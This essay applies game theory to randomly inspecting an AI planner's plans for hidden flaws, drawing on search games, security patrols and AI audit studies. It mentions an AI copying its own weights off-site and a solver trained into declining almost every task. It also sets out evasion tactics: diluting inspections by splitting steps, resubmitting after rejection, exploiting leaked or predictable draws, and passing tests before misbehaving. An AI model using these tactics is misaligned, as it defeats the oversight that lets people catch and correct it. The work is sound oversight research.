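Yao's principle, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao drew from von Neumann's theorem in 1977, can be used to test any proposed rule. The worst-case result of the best randomised rule equals the result of the best deterministic rule against the hardest random placement of the flaw. We can therefore prove a limit on all randomised rules by choosing one random placement and examining only the deterministic rules. If the planner is equally likely to put the flaw in any of the 16 steps, inspecting any four steps finds it 25% of the time, so no rule can guarantee more than uniform sampling does.

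### When some steps can do more damage

Suppose that a missed flaw in branch A does harm 2 and a missed flaw anywhere else does harm 1. With a single flaw, the sets matter only through $p_i$, the total probability that the overseer inspects step $i$. The planner will choose the step with the largest value of $h_i(1-p_i)$, so the overseer has to solve

$$\min_p \max_i\; h_i(1-p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 4,\; 0 \le p_i \le 1.$$

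To keep the expected harm at step $i$ down to $v$, the overseer needs $p_i \ge 1 - v/h_i$. It can lower $v$ until these probabilities use up the budget:

$$4\left(1 - \frac{v}{2}\right) + 12\,(1 - v) = 4.$$

The solution is $v = 12/14$, or 0.857. The overseer inspects each step in A with probability 0.571 and each step outside A with probability 0.143.

| Rule | Chance per step in A | Chance per step elsewhere | Expected harm, flaw in A | Expected harm, flaw elsewhere |
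|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Always inspect A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Minimax | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Under uniform sampling, the planner puts its flaw in branch A, and the expected harm is 1.5. If the overseer always inspects A, the planner puts the flaw in another branch, and the expected harm is 1.0. Under the minimax rule, the expected harm is the same whichever branch the planner chooses.

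Yao's principle confirms that 0.857 is the best possible. Suppose the planner places the flaw in each step of A with probability 1/28 and in each other step with probability 1/14. Without inspections, the expected harm is 16/14. Inspecting any step prevents 1/14, because the steps in A are twice as harmful but half as likely to hold the flaw. Any four inspections therefore leave an expected harm of 12/14, or about 0.857. Flaws in A do the most damage, but the planner places the flaw there only one time in seven because the overseer inspects A so often.

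A large gap in harm can justify never inspecting some steps. Suppose a flaw in A did harm 10 and the overseer had only three inspections. It should use all three in A, opening each step there with probability 75%. A flaw in A would then have an expected harm of 2.5, while a flaw in a step the overseer never inspects would do a harm of only 1.

The calculation can also allow for flaws that the overseer fails to recognise when it inspects a step. If it recognises a flaw in an inspected step $i$ with probability $d_i$, the expected harm to equalise becomes $h_i(1 - d_i p_i)$. Suppose a flaw does a harm of 2 in A and 1 elsewhere, and the overseer has four inspections as before, but recognises half the flaws in the steps it inspects in A and all the flaws in those it inspects elsewhere. If it inspects no step twice, its best strategy is to inspect every step in A every time, which gives a worst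 expected harm of 1.0. The planner gains nothing by predicting this deterministic rule, since a flaw does an expected harm of 1 wherever the planner puts it.

Li and colleagues derive their weights on sub-claims from the same kind of game, except that the aggregator determines which combinations of answers the planner has to falsify.

### Drawing exactly four checks

As with uniform sampling, the overseer should draw a fixed number of steps, so it needs a lottery over whole sets of four. In this example, it can inspect two steps in A and two elsewhere with probability 5/7, and three in A and one elsewhere with probability 2/7, choosing at random within each group. A step in A then has a chance of

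$$\frac{5}{7} \times \frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{7} \times \frac{3}{4} = 0.571,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.143 for the others.

The following method works for any list of probabilities that adds up to four. The overseer shuffles the steps and lays them end to end along a line four units long, giving each step a length equal to its probability. It then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and inspects the steps that lie at $u$, $1+u$, $2+u$ and $3+u$. No step is longer than one unit, so the overseer always gets four different steps.

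### Reaching a step through its branch

So far, the overseer has been able to inspect any step directly, but in many trees it must first open a branch, which takes effort. Alpern and Lidbetter (2016), in *Constant Factor Approximate Solutions for Expanding Search on General Networks*, describe a game with this structure, which they introduced in 2013. A hider chooses a point in a network. The searcher starts at the root and extends the searched area one connection at a time, always from a point it has already reached. Returning to an earlier point adds nothing to the length searched, just as an overseer can return to an opened branch without further effort. The searcher tries to minimise the total length searched before it finds the hider.

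If the searcher knows the hiding probabilities, it should start with the part of the tree that has the highest density, or probability per unit of length. An informed hider removes this advantage by using the equal branch density distribution. At every junction, it divides its probability among the branches in proportion to each branch's total length, so they all have the same density.

The searcher replies with a biased depth-first strategy. At each junction it picks a branch at random and searches all of it before moving on to the other. If the branches $a$ and $b$ have a combined length of $\mu_x$, it takes $a$ first with probability

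$$p(a) = \frac12 + \frac{D_a - D_b}{2\mu_x},$$

where $D_a$ is the average distance from the junction to the endpoints of $a$, weighted by the hider's probabilities. The bias favours the branch with deeper endpoints. With both sides playing optimally, the expected search length is

$$V = \frac12(\mu + D),$$

where $\mu$ is the length of the whole tree and $D$ is the average depth of its endpoints.

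In a small example plan, the root leads to a single step B and to a closed branch A with two steps. Opening A takes one unit of effort, as does inspecting each step, so the total is $\mu = 4$. Branch A accounts for three of the four units, so the planner puts its flaw there with probability 3/4 (3/8 for each step) and in B with probability 1/4. The average depth is $D = \frac34 \times 2 + \frac14 \times 1 = 1.75$, which gives $V = 2.875$.

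The overseer starts with A with probability $\frac12 + \frac{2-1}{8} = \frac58$. If the flaw is in B, the overseer finds it after four units when it starts with A and after one unit when it starts with B, for an average of 2.875. If the flaw is in A, the overseer finds it after an average of 2.5 units when it starts with A and 3.5 units when it starts with B, which again gives 2.875 overall. If the overseer started with each branch with equal probability, the planner could raise the average to 3 by hiding the flaw in A.

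In some plans, several branches lead to the same step, so the plan isn't a tree. Nobody has an exact solution for every such network, but Alpern and Lidbetter give a strategy whose worst-case expected search length is at most about 1.21 times the optimum.

In Alpern and Lidbetter (2023), *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Binary Tree with Unreliable Locational Information*, the searcher gets a hint at each junction about which branch holds the target, and the hint is right with a known probability. The searcher in this version must also walk back along the paths it has searched. If the tree has two branches, of lengths 3 and 5, and the hint is right two thirds of the time, the searcher should go straight to the longer branch with probability 1/13 and otherwise follow the hint. This lowers the worst-case expected search time from 8 without hints to about 6.8. Always following the hint is almost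 never optimal, because the hider would exploit it.

For an overseer, the hint could be a warning, from a monitoring system or an opposing AI, that narrows the flaw down only to a branch. The calculation assumes that the planner can't affect how often the hint is right. That assumption would be wrong if the hint depended on descriptions the planner wrote.

### Finding a flaw within a fixed budget

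A rule that finds the flaw quickly on average may not be the one most likely to find it before the budget runs out. Suppose the overseer of the small plan has three units of effort. Under the biased depth-first strategy, it starts with A five times out of eight, spends all three units there and never reaches B, so a flaw in B has only a 37.5% chance of detection.

The overseer can do much better by sometimes inspecting only one of A's two steps. With probability 2/3, it should inspect B, open A and inspect one of A's steps at random. With probability 1/3, it should open A and inspect both steps. It then finds the flaw with probability 2/3 wherever the planner puts it.

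The same reasoning applies to the earlier version of the migration plan in which branches B, C and D are open but opening A uses one of the four units. If all flaws do equal harm, the overseer should open A with probability 4/13 and inspect three of its steps, and otherwise inspect four of the twelve open steps. Each flaw then has a 3/13 (23.1%) chance of being detected, compared with 25% when all 16 steps are visible.

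Sometimes the overseer doesn't know how much time it will have. Lidbetter (2019), in *Search and Rescue in the Face of Uncertain Threats*, studies rescuers who may be trapped or captured at each location they search, which resembles a review that may be cut short. Suppose a plan has two steps, and the review can continue after inspecting the first with probability 0.5 and after inspecting the second with probability 0.8. In Lidbetter's solution, the hider chooses each location with probability proportional to $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the chance of surviving a search there, and the searcher chooses where to begin with the same probabilities. The overseer should therefore start with the first step, which is riskier to inspect, 80% of the time. It then finds the flaw with probability 0.48, whichever step contains it. If the overseer always started with the second step, the planner could hide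 the flaw in the first and be caught with probability only 0.4.

### Questions that rule out part of the plan

Some checks test several steps at once. An overseer might run the first eight steps of the migration on a copy of the database and test the records. If the records are intact, and any flaw would show up in them immediately, the flaw must be in a later step.

Caracci and colleagues study searches of this kind with a fixed number of questions $k$. The target is at one of $n$ positions on a line, and each question reveals which side of a chosen point it is on. Ordinary binary search, which keeps halving the possible range, always succeeds if $n \le 2^k$, so four questions can find a flaw among 16 steps. Inspecting four single steps would find it only 25% of the time.

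With fewer questions, the searcher can't cover every position. A deterministic search with three questions can find the target in at most seven of 16 positions, so by Yao's principle no randomised search can guarantee more than a 7/16 chance (about 44%) of finding it. The optimal strategy picks a stretch of the line at random and runs binary search inside it. Choosing the stretches takes care because the ends of the line are easier to cover than the middle. Caracci and colleagues build the set of stretches with modular arithmetic and show that a computer can draw one in time proportional to $\log n$. For some values of $n$ and $k$, the hider also has to choose positions with unequal probabilities to avoid helping the searcher.

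Their second result concerns trees, where the searcher picks a connection and learns which side of it holds the target. The linear program for this game has exponentially many variables, but their algorithm solves it in time $2^k$ multiplied by a polynomial in $n$, which is practical for the small budgets that matter here. When $k$ can be large, even finding the searcher's best reply to a known hiding pattern is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method for all cases.

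### Trees with alternatives

Sometimes an overseer needs to be certain of its answer about a tree, and the question is how many leaves it must read. Suppose a plan includes the claim that every service has at least one working backup. This claim is an AND over services, with an OR over each service's backups. Larger claims of this kind can alternate between AND and OR for many levels.

A deterministic reader may have to read all $n$ leaves. A planner that knows the reading order can arrange the facts so that the first backup of every service fails and the reader has to check the second. It can do the same at every level, so the reader can't skip any leaves.

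Marc Snir's 1985 randomised algorithm avoids this. At each node, it picks one of the two children at random to evaluate first. If the result settles the node, because an OR has a true child or an AND has a false one, the algorithm skips the other child. According to Khan and Neininger's *Probabilistic Analysis for Randomized Game Tree Evaluation*, Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson proved in 1986 that the expected number of leaves read is at most of order $n^{0.753}$, whatever the values at the leaves. They also proved that no randomised algorithm can improve on this order.

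When two services each have one working and one broken backup, the reader finds the working one first in half of cases, so it reads an average of 1.5 backups per service, or three in total instead of four. For the worst arrangement of values, Khan and Neininger's exact formula gives 8.75 expected reads for 16 leaves and about 205 for 1,024. The number of reads varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 28% of the mean in large trees, so an overseer should keep some effort in reserve.

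*Separation and Collapse of Equilibria Inequalities on AND-OR Trees without Shape Constraints* (2024) defines a randomised algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so the minimax theorem applies here too. But the saving comes from mixing AND and OR. If all 16 steps of the migration must be sound, and they are, any reader that wants certainty has to inspect all 16.

### Patrols and ticket inspections

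Security agencies have used this kind of calculation for years. In a security game, a defender reveals a random schedule, and an attacker watches it before choosing a target. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a system that has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007.

The US Coast Guard began using a similar system, PROTECT, for its patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. As *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) explains, risk analysts assign each target a value based on possible deaths and economic damage. The program lists the routes a boat can complete in the time available, and what the crew does at each stop, and calculates a probability for each route. The chance of protecting a target is the sum, over all routes, of the route's probability multiplied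 by how effective the crew would be at that target on that route. This is a lottery over whole schedules, like the draw of four inspections.

The number of possible routes grows very quickly, but many of them protect the same targets equally well. Merging those routes and discarding inferior ones cut the calculation for 90-minute patrols from 30 seconds and 540 MB of memory to 11 seconds and 20 MB.

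Patrol records show that before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were few on another. Afterwards, no day had so few patrols, and boats visited the more valuable targets consistently. The U.S. Coast Guard also reports that the evaluation in Boston eliminated patrol patterns and led to more patrols at high-value sites. A team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, but this is weaker evidence than the patrol records because crews also received better guidance on how to patrol and there was no comparison port.

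In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) compared game-theoretic inspection schedules with uniformly random ones in a controlled trial on a Los Angeles train line where passengers need tickets but pass no gates. The trial covered 21 weekdays in 2013. Officers carried a phone that showed their schedule and gave them a new one if an arrest or a delay interrupted them. They didn't know which type of schedule they were following.

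| Per 30 minutes of patrol | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Officers on the game-theoretic schedules caught 63% more people, even though officers on the uniform schedules could move to a better location and did so on eight of ten days. But the game-theoretic group also checked 59% more passengers. In both groups, about 16% of the passengers checked were caught, so nearly all of the gain came from sending officers to busier trains and stations.

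The trial by Delle Fave and colleagues shows that an organisation can compute such rules and follow them in the field, and that stakes-based weights improve on uniform ones. But they acknowledge that riders had too little time to learn the schedules, so the trial doesn't show how well the rules work once people adapt to them.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The overseer has to know how much harm each step could do. If a flaw in A causes a harm of 4 but the overseer plans for 2, the planner can cause an expected harm of 1.71 there. With the correct figure, the overseer could have chosen a rule with a worst case of 0.92.

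It also has to inspect at the probabilities it calculated. In simulations of the Boston patrols, Shieh and colleagues varied the actual chance of protecting each target by up to 10 or 20 percentage points from the planned one. This weakened the minimax schedule because many targets tie for the worst result, so a shortfall at any of them helps the attacker. In the migration plan, if interruptions lower the inspection probability in A from 57% to 47%, the planner's best result rises from 0.857 to 1.06.

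PROTECT assumes an attacker that usually prefers better targets but sometimes makes mistakes, instead of using the minimax schedule. In the simulations, its schedule did better than minimax across the range of attackers that the Coast Guard considered realistic. Uniform patrols did well only against attackers that chose targets almost at random. An overseer could model an error-prone planner in the same way, but would lose the minimax guarantee if the planner turned out to be better than expected.

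As with uniform sampling, the tree has to be fixed before the draw, and the planner can still gain by splitting its work more finely. If it splits A into 40 steps, each of which could still do harm 2, the overseer's best rule with four inspections is to open each of those steps with probability 10% and open nothing else. The worst expected harm is then 1.8.

The analysis above also assumes that the plan contains a single flaw. If each flaw does separate damage and the overseer rejects the plan after finding any of them, the planner does best against the lottery above by hiding four flaws outside A. There is a 49% chance that all four escape detection, so the expected harm is 1.97. The chance of catching at least one of several flaws depends on which steps the overseer tends to inspect in the same draw, so it can't be calculated from the separate probabilities $p_i$ alone. *A review of minimum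 cost box searching games* (2025) lists as open problems both games in which the searcher has to find only some of several hidden objects and games in which detection is more reliable in some places than in others.

Finally, a worst-case rule does worse against honest mistakes. If 70% of honest flaws are in A, always inspecting A leaves an expected harm of 0.3 per flawed plan, while the minimax rule leaves 0.857. Against an informed planner, switching to the minimax rule only reduces the harm from 1.0 to 0.857. With these stakes, switching is worthwhile only if the overseer believes there is at least an 80% chance that a flawed plan comes from an informed planner.

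## Deterrence, commitment and keeping the draw secret

The allocation rules so far are designed to catch a flaw that is already in the plan. A planner that chooses whether to include a flaw may leave it out if the overseer is likely enough to catch it and the consequences for the planner are bad enough.

### The deterrence threshold

Suppose the planner gains $G$ if the overseer misses the flaw and loses $P$ if the overseer catches it, both compared with submitting a sound plan. If the overseer catches the flaw with probability $p$, including it is worth $(1-p)G - pP$ to the planner. This is negative when

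$$p > \frac{G}{G+P}.$$

Four random inspections of the 16-step migration plan catch a single flaw 25% of the time, so they deter the planner only if the penalty is more than three times the gain. Weaker inspection needs a larger penalty:

| Inspection | Chance of catching the flaw | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Four random steps of 16 | 25% | $3G$ |
| A 12.5% floor outside branch A | 12.5% | $7G$ |
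| Four random steps of 16, with the 13.6% recognition rate of Anthropic's testers | 3.4% | $28G$ |
| Four random steps of a plan padded to 400 | 1% | $99G$ |

Minimax inspection probabilities depend on how much harm a flaw does, but the deterrence threshold depends on what the planner gains. If the planner's gain is $G$ at each of the 16 steps and the penalty is $P$, deterrence takes just over $16G/(G+P)$ inspections per plan. That is about four when the penalty is three times the gain and two when it is seven times, so the overseer can make fewer inspections by raising the penalty.

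Deterrence can be worth far more than detection. If every flaw in the running example is deliberate and the planner stays honest above the threshold, all plans are sound and the overseer earns 1 per plan, compared with the 0.35 it earned from random inspection when a fifth of the plans were flawed. Just below the threshold, the planner puts a flaw in every plan, and the overseer can do no better than reject them all and earn 0.

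Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, find the same abrupt change at a threshold in a model of benefit claims. Half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone caught overclaiming in an audit pays a penalty of 4. Compared with telling the truth, an applicant who lies gains 1 if not audited and loses 3 if audited, so lying is profitable when the audit rate is below 25%. The agency's average payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.875 as the rate passes that point. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that they then do whatever is worst for the agency, so the agency should audit at a rate slightly above 25%.

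When the number of audits is fixed, each applicant's chance of being checked falls as more applicants claim the higher payment. Suppose there are 100 applicants. If all of them are honest, 50 claim the higher payment, and 13 audits check more than a quarter of those claims. But if all 100 claim it, 13 audits check only 13%, so each applicant gains by lying when the others lie. Das and colleagues prove that with 25 audits or fewer, everyone lying is an equilibrium under every possible audit rule. An overseer who shares a budget among many AI agents should take this risk seriously, especially if the agents are copies of one model and likely to make the same choice.

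### What counts as a penalty for an AI system

The most direct penalty is a training signal. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that training gives a model an incentive only in the sense that it makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Here the gain $G$ and the penalty $P$ are amounts of reward. If a missed flaw adds 1, a caught flaw subtracts 2 and the overseer catches a quarter of flaws, flawed plans get 0.25 more reward on average than sound ones, and training reinforces them. The developer can raise the penalty but may not know the gain, which could be a side effect of another reward, such as one for finishing quickly.

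Rejecting the plan is a weaker penalty. Suppose the planner values approval of a sound plan at 1, approval of a flawed one at $1+G$, and rejection at 0. A planner caught submitting a flawed plan is then only 1 worse off than if it had submitted a sound one, so inspection that catches a quarter of flaws deters it only if $G$ is below 1/3.

Even that assumes the planner can't try again. If it can resubmit a flawed plan twice after rejection, and each attempt has an independent 25% chance of detection, one of the three attempts gets through 98% of the time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a firm caught by the regulator can pay to redesign its violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, extra monitoring that stays below a certain level may only lead the regulator to catch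 one redesign after another, which adds work without reducing harm. False alarms also take up reviewers' time if people must review every violation that an AI monitor flags.

The overseer could also reduce the planner's autonomy by inspecting every step of its next hundred plans or shutting it down. This penalty is as large as the value the planner places on its future work, so a planner that expects its developer to replace it next week would lose little.

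The required inspection rate also depends on when the overseer inspects. The threshold $G/(G+P)$ applies when the overseer catches the flaw before the agent acts, so the planner gains nothing. If the overseer inspects afterwards and the planner keeps its gain, the condition becomes $p > G/P$. With a penalty of $3G$, the required rate rises from 25% to 33%. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even inspecting every time does not deter the planner. Agarwal and colleagues' model includes this case as an equilibrium in which the AI always misbehaves and the auditor always audits.

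For some planners, one success could outweigh any penalty. If a step would copy the planner's own weights to a server that the developer doesn't control, the developer may have no way to penalise the planner afterwards. If the planner values that success at 1,000 times the largest penalty available, deterrence requires a detection rate above 99.9%. The oversight budget can't cover enough inspection to reach that rate, so the overseer has to prevent the step from running, for example by denying the agent network access. Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes, though they may make a planner check its work more carefully.

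An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) describes a partial solution for an AI that nobody can punish. The developer tests the AI on simulated tasks, which the AI can't tell from the real one, and the AI doesn't remember earlier tasks. By committing to enough of these tests, the developer can screen out a misaligned AI or make it behave well in deployment, as reliably as desired. Screening still works if the developer can't commit.

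Adding tests lowers an AI's best chance of passing them all and then misbehaving on the real task. Suppose the AI misbehaves with probability $m$ on every task, and the developer deploys it only if it behaves well in all $n$ tests. The probability that it reaches the real task and misbehaves there is $m(1-m)^n$. This is highest at $m = 1/(n+1)$, where the AI succeeds 3.9% of the time with nine tests and 0.4% with 99. A higher $m$ lowers its chance of success because it becomes more likely to fail a test first. These figures assume that the AI can't distinguish the tests from real work.

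### An overseer who decides afresh each time

A threshold deters a planner only if the planner expects the overseer to keep inspecting. Once the planner stops including flaws, the overseer spends time on inspections that find nothing and is tempted to skip them. Game theorists call this conflict an inspection game.

Suppose checking a whole plan reveals any flaw in it but takes overseer time worth 0.3. Approving a sound plan is still worth 1 and approving a flawed one −3. Checking avoids a loss of 3 when the plan is flawed, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10% of plans are flawed. If the overseer always checks, the planner stops including flaws, and the overseer no longer has a reason to check. Once the overseer stops checking, the planner always includes a flaw, and checking becomes worthwhile again.

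The only equilibrium is mixed, with both sides choosing at random. The planner includes a flaw in exactly 10% of plans, which leaves the overseer indifferent about checking. The overseer checks with probability $G/(G+P)$, which leaves the planner indifferent about including a flaw.

| | Plans checked | Plans flawed | Overseer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides afresh, penalty $3G$ | 25% | 10% | 0.60 |
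| Decides afresh, penalty $9G$ | 10% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Commits to a rate, penalty $3G$ | 26% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Commits to a rate, penalty $9G$ | 11% | 0% | 0.97 |

Tripling the penalty doesn't reduce the number of flawed plans if the overseer decides each time whether to check. The overseer checks less often, because a lower rate is now enough to make the planner indifferent. An overseer who commits to a rate slightly above the threshold gets no flawed plans, and a higher penalty means that commitment takes fewer checks to keep.

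Agarwal and colleagues derive the same pattern for an AI solver and an AI auditor. In equilibrium, the solver behaves well and the auditor audits with probabilities

$$p_{\text{align}} = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{audit}} = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}.$$

Here the auditor gains $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching misbehaviour, and loses $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each audit and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for each false alarm. The solver keeps its gain $\Omega$ from misbehaving even if the auditor catches it, but then loses $r_A - r_M$. Raising the solver's penalty changes only how often the auditor audits, not how often the solver misbehaves. Rewarding the auditor more for each catch makes the solver behave well more often. In the running example, where $r_{\text{catch}} = 3$, $r_{\text{audit}} = 0.3$ and $r_{\text{fp}} = 0$, the solver behaves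 well 90% of the time, and doubling $r_{\text{catch}}$ raises this to 95%.

In the model used by Das and colleagues, the auditor announces its rates and keeps to them. Higher penalties can only help, because if the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its audit rate and spend less on audits without changing anyone's behaviour. In the benefits example, raising the penalty from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold from 25% to 12.5%. Das and colleagues also give a method for an auditor who doesn't know how many applicants belong to each type. The auditor announces different rates and learns from the results, and its average shortfall per round compared with the best fixed rates shrinks towards zero.

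That result leaves out efforts to avoid detection. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, by Dechenaux and Samuel, models a firm that can invest in such efforts. The largest possible fine is best when inspections are a surprise, but a smaller one may be better when the regulator announces them. A planner also has more reason to disguise its flaws when the penalty is high, so an overseer who raises the penalty should check whether inspectors still recognise flaws in the branches they inspect.

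An automated overseer can commit to inspections more easily than a busy team can, because a program can make the draw and start the inspection without anyone deciding whether the plan deserves one. A team can partly commit itself by setting aside inspection hours in advance and publishing afterwards how many plans it inspected. Without these measures, a long run of clean results will make the inspection hours look wasted.

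### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the mixed equilibrium is hard to reach in training, because models adjust gradually and can keep circling it. They therefore change the rewards during training. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, act as solver and auditor. The solver either writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor either raises no objection or writes a test that it predicts the program will fail. After each block of training, a controller measures the pair's performance on held-out problems and picks the next set of rewards from eight options. It favours sets that have worked well recently but keeps trying the others.

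The controller's target gives 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses. Over 80 rounds, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended between 59.8% and 62.2% in three comparison runs, two with fixed rewards for both models and one that trained only the solver.

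Part of the improvement came from declining more often. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward runs, but it also solved fewer problems. In another run, which trained only the solver and rewarded it for declining, the solver declined almost everything. A planner under heavy penalties could likewise become useless by refusing any task with some risk of a flaw.

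Each result comes from a single training run. The auditor also read every program the solver wrote, so the experiment tests how rewards shape behaviour when there is always a check, and does not show whether a model would respond to a 25% chance of being checked.

### Announcing the rule and hiding the draw

An overseer can commit to a rule for choosing inspections without revealing which ones it will choose. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a number to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, four of which the auditor checks. In one condition, the company knows which four rounds the auditor drew. In the other, it knows only that the auditor will draw four at random.

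| What the company knows | How it reports | Runs in which the auditor detects it | Average round of first detection | Misreporting in unaudited rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rounds drawn | Honestly when audited, 0.05 too high otherwise | 0% | Never | 400 |
| Only the rule | Always 0.05 too high | 100% | 1.3 | 400 |
| Only the rule | Honestly in four guessed rounds, 0.05 too high otherwise | 100% | 2.1 | 257 |

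The last column multiplies the error in each unaudited round by the 1,000 people each report covers, then adds up the results. The detection rates follow almost directly from the setup, since a random guess has a 1 in 495 chance of matching the auditor's four rounds. Burnat and Davidson didn't give the company any payoffs or let it react to detection, so a company that always overstated misreported as much in unaudited rounds under the private draw as the informed company did under the disclosed one. Hiding the draw gave the auditor evidence of misreporting, but deterring it would also require a penalty.

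One simulated auditor started with two scheduled audits and planned to check every later round if it saw a suspicious gap. The company reported honestly in those two rounds, so the auditor never ran the extra audits.

Secrecy also doesn't help when the evidence is weak. In another test, the company based its reports on 100 people instead of 1,000. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 0.031 to 0.098, and an overstatement of 0.05 passed every audit. Requiring a minimum sample size solved that problem, but it would also penalise a company that honestly had few people to report on.

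Field evidence shows that people exploit predictable inspections. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports an experiment on illegal sales of hake that varied how often inspectors visited markets and whether their schedule was predictable. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule.

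Unannounced inspections can still be predictable. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, study US nursing homes, where inspectors arrive without warning but at fairly regular intervals. The homes make less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approaches, and patient survival follows the same pattern.

An overseer could create this problem by inspecting exactly one plan in every block of four. If the planner sees which plan the overseer inspected, it knows that the overseer won't inspect the rest of the block. On average, this exempts 1.5 of every four plans, or 37.5%. Within a single plan, a fixed number of inspections is still best because the planner commits to all the steps at once. When plans are submitted one after another, the overseer should decide independently whether to inspect each one.

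*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators who work inside AI companies. A predictable schedule may give a company time to select documents or influence its staff before the evaluators arrive. One alternative the paper considers is unannounced random spot checks, which are already standard in nuclear safeguards and food safety.

Hiding the inspectors completely can weaken deterrence, however. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) explains that public transport passengers who see uniformed ticket inspectors think detection is more likely and have more reason to buy a ticket, but they can also avoid the inspectors. Plainclothes inspectors may catch more offenders but deter fewer people. An overseer can get both deterrence and detection by publishing the inspection rate and past results while keeping the next draw private.

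### When a predictable date is better

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) describes a case in which random timing is the wrong choice. An agent runs a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and at each moment it privately works or shirks. An inspection reveals whether the agent has ever shirked, and if it has, the principal ends the project. The principal commits to the timing of inspections and looks for the timing that keeps the agent working with as little inspection as possible.

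Inspections should come at regular, known intervals if the agent's main task is to achieve a breakthrough, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if its main task is to prevent a breakdown. The timing differs because an inspection happens only if the project is still running.

Suppose the principal plans one inspection of a research project, and the agent either works throughout or shirks throughout. An honest agent has a 50% chance of finishing each month, while a shirker's project has only a 10% chance of ending. If the inspection is fixed for the end of month two, the principal has to inspect 25% of honest agents and catches 81% of shirkers. If the principal instead inspects at the end of month one with probability 1/2, and otherwise never, it still inspects 25% of honest agents but catches only 45% of shirkers. Shirking prolongs the research, so most shirkers are still there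 at a late inspection and the principal loses little by waiting.

If the two rates are swapped, shirking makes the project likely to collapse. The fixed inspection at the end of month two then reaches 81% of honest agents but only 25% of shirkers, because most shirkers' projects have already failed. Inspecting at the end of month one with probability 90% uses the same expected budget and catches 45% of shirkers, so it is the better choice here despite the 10% chance of no inspection.

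More regular timing works better when inspections are imperfect, because a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. In that case, Ball and Knoepfle recommend preventing breakdowns with a period of no inspections after each one, followed by random timing. If inspections are very unreliable, regular intervals are best for both types of project.

Known dates work in this model because shirking can leave evidence that doesn't disappear. An agent that shirked in January can't make up for it by working on inspection day. By contrast, nursing homes can at least partly prepare for a visit, and the company in Burnat and Davidson's simulation could report honestly whenever it expected an audit. An overseer might therefore inspect a long research task on known dates if the overseer has a complete log that the agent can't edit. In a database migration, the aim is mainly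 to avoid a breakdown, so random timing works better under the model.

### The condition behind every random rule

All the random rules require that the planner not learn the draw before it commits to the plan. The overseer can ensure this by drawing after the planner has submitted a fixed plan. If the overseer instead inspects actions while the agent carries them out, it needs a separate draw for each action and must keep that draw secret until the agent has committed to the action.

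According to Zhu, Zuo and Sun's *Blindfold* (2026), Gans and Holden's *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) holds that random oversight can deter an agent that pursues its own payoff only if the agent can't learn the draw before it acts.

A higher penalty can't make up for a leaked draw. Suppose the overseer inspects with a probability well above the threshold, but the planner learns the draw in advance for one plan in ten. In the other nine plans, the threat of a penalty keeps the planner honest. In the tenth, the planner can put a flaw in a step that it knows the overseer won't open, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. One plan in ten is then flawed, but the overseer's inspections find no flaws.

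Leaks also distort any estimate of how often an agent misbehaves. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the overseer audits a random share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the estimated rate of attempted violations can be up to $(1-\varepsilon)D$ below the true rate. Here $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent can tell, before it commits, whether the overseer will audit it.
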